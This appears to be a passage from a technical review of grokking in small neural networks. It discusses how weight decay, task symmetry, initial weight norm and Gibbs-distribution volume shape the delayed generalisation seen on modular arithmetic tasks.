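Small algorithmic tasks give the most vivid support for the idea that decay replaces a complicated solution with a simple one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables, such as division modulo 97, from a random part of the entries. With half the table for training, the network fitted its training entries in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the held-out entries right. They called this late jump grokking. When the task was composing permutations of five objects, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalise within 100,000 steps as those trained with most other changes. Decay towards the initial weights instead of zero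 worked almost as well, so they concluded that a prior in favour of small weights explains only part of the benefit.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs and AdamW with $\gamma = 1$. It fitted the training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through them. The final network represents each number as angles at only five frequencies, adds the angles using trigonometric identities and computes the answer from the sums. The matrix from its hidden units to its 113 outputs has a rank of about 10.

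They then tracked two quantities during training: the loss after deleting the five frequencies, and the loss after deleting everything else. Both changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the trigonometric mechanism. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised part, and test accuracy jumped only during this last stage. In their setting, grokking didn't occur without regularisation.

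Varma and colleagues (2023) explain the order of events by arguing that a general rule needs less weight norm than memorising many answers, so weight decay eventually favours the rule. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, they correctly predicted two new effects from this account, ungrokking and semi-grokking. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the late jump reaches only partial test accuracy.

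The timing of grokking also fits. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) points out that decay is the only force on the weights along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. The delay before grokking should therefore be inversely proportional to the decay strength $\gamma$. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength.

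| Decay coefficient | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, shortened the time sixfold. That time includes memorising the training data, which stronger decay didn't speed up. Measured from the end of memorisation, the delay shortened by a factor of roughly twelve. The useful range of decay ends abruptly. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a sweep of 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, some networks with too much decay fitted the training data and then lost the fit, much as the product of weights collapses in the small example.

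*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives more direct evidence for the removal stage. It compares learning rules that don't all follow the gradient, some of which keep adding weight in directions that don't affect the training outputs. The amount of weight left in those directions at the end of training separated the networks that generalised from those that didn't, with no overlap across nine configurations of three seeds each.

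### Generalising without weight decay

The best-known grokking run by Power and colleagues, which took a million steps, used Adam with no weight decay. Even so, later work such as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) often cites their experiments as showing that decay is essential for grokking.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, make the same point with a two-layer network that learned modular addition from 80% of the pairs and reached perfect test accuracy without weight decay. They conclude that generalisation comes from learning the symmetries of the task, such as $a+b = b+a$, and that decay mainly tidies the representation afterwards.

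The result shows that decay isn't necessary, but 80% is a lot of data. The mirror image of a held-out pair has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so a network that had learned only $a+b = b+a$ would get about 80% of the held-out answers right. With 30% of the pairs, it would get only about 30% right. Similarly, Yunis found that a transformer trained without decay generalised with 90% of the data but not, in the time allowed, with 30%. Hwang and Park also added a loss that penalises violations of the symmetries, which sped up generalisation by as much as a hundredfold. The speed-up is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks, because making the answers to $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ agree in effect gives the network labels for held-out pairs.

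*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a theoretical model, where late generalisation can occur without decay but the regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given test error. The size of the initial weights also matters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plot loss against the norm of the weights and typically find an L shape for training loss and a U shape for test loss. Large weights can fit the training data but not new data, so a network that starts with them generalises only once they have shrunk. Using this picture, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. The long delay therefore depends partly on the set-up, and decay is one of several things that can end it.

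### A theory of gradient descent with decay

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, try to prove for a broad class of networks that decay reduces test error during training. They study networks with residual connections, trained with squared error, full gradients, an L2 penalty and no noise. Their strongest assumption is that the weights that fit the training data perfectly form a barrier between the starting point and the region around zero. Decay pulls the weights towards zero, so they must pass close to a perfect fit, where the training loss is of order $\eta^2$ and its gradient of order $\eta$.

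To get from there to test error, they divide the input space into $N$ cells, one around each training input. If $x$ lies in the cell of $x_i$, and $g$ is the true function, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-g(x)\|^2 \le 3\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2}_{\text{variation}} + 3\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f(x_i)-y_i\|^2}_{\text{training error}} + 3\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y_i-g(x)\|^2}_{\text{data error}}.$$

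The part that decay shrinks is the variation, meaning how much the network's predictions change within a cell. If all the weights of a linear layer shrink by a fraction $\eta\gamma$, so do differences between its outputs, and the squared differences shrink by about $2\eta\gamma$. For layers that scale in roughly this way, Wang and colleagues prove that a bound $V$ on the variation satisfies, after $k$ further steps,

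$$V_k \le (1-2\eta\gamma)^k\,V_0 + C_1\epsilon + C_2\,U(\theta_0) + \frac{C_3}{\gamma}\max\|\nabla L_S\|,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the layers depart from exact scaling, $U(\theta_0)$ is the penalised loss when the count starts, and the maximum runs over those $k$ steps. Grokking is then the case where the training error becomes small well before the variation does. The wait is of order $1/(\eta\gamma)$, as in the other decay accounts.

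The theorem usefully limits the test error only if the remaining terms are small, and the last one can be large. Near a perfect fit, the gradient is of order $\eta$, so this term is of order $\eta/\gamma$. That ratio is 20 in D'Angelo and colleagues' classifier, which has $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$. If training settles at a minimum of the penalised loss, $\nabla L_S = -\gamma\theta$ and the term equals $C_3\|\theta\|$, which more training can't reduce. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the weights stay near the perfect fit for long enough.

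The data error doesn't change during training, and it is large in the tasks that made grokking famous. In modular addition, neighbouring inputs have different answers, so a network whose predictions were constant within each cell would get most held-out pairs wrong. The theory also assumes inputs with a continuous distribution, which excludes arithmetic on discrete symbols. It fits tasks much better when nearby inputs have similar labels. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions about grokking as qualitative mechanisms, not precise predictions.

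### Volume at positive temperature

These arguments concern the minimum of the penalised loss, or a noise-free path towards it. At a positive temperature, the Gibbs distribution also depends on volume, as in the comparison between flat and deep basins. In a wide layer, the effect of volume can cancel the bias towards low rank.

Give the two-layer example $n$ hidden units, so that the output is $p = a_1b_1 + \dots + a_nb_n$. The cheapest way to produce $p$ still costs $\gamma|p|$, whatever $n$ is. Under the Gibbs distribution, though, the probability of $p$ includes every combination of weights that produces it:

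$$p_\infty(p) \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}(p-s)^2}\,\pi_n(p),$$

where $s$ is the target and $\pi_n$ is the density of $p$ when all the weights come from the Gaussian factor. With one hidden unit, $\pi_1$ is infinite at zero, so the pull towards zero is stronger than the penalty alone would give. With two units, $\pi_2$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda|p|}$, which matches the penalty exactly because $\lambda = \beta\gamma$. With many units, $\pi_n$ is close to a Gaussian with variance $n/\lambda^2$. It is smooth at zero, so it shrinks weak channels without removing them.

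Suppose the target is 0.05, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$. The penalised loss is minimised at an output of zero, because the target is below $\gamma$. With 1,000 hidden units, however, the Gibbs distribution has an average output of 0.0495 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the channel is almost fully retained. A wide layer can produce a small nonzero output in so many ways that this outweighs the penalty on the larger weights required. The same holds for two matrices when the hidden layer is much wider than the input and output, because the entries of the product are then nearly independent Gaussians under the prior, which does not favour low rank. The bias towards low rank returns as the noise weakens at fixed $\gamma$. At $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$, the average output in this example falls to about 0.006.

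The removal stage of grokking also differs in the Gibbs picture, because leftover weights keep the spread of the Gaussian factor instead of shrinking to zero. In the modular addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues, $\gamma$ was 1 and there were about 3,800 training pairs, so at $\beta = N$ the leftover spread would be 0.016 per weight, which may be small enough not to matter. With a more ordinary decay of 0.001 it would be 0.51, and the leftover weights would probably spoil the predictions on new pairs. Late generalisation isn't limited to this type of network or training. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, and they suggest that it can occur in any model whose training weighs error against complexity.
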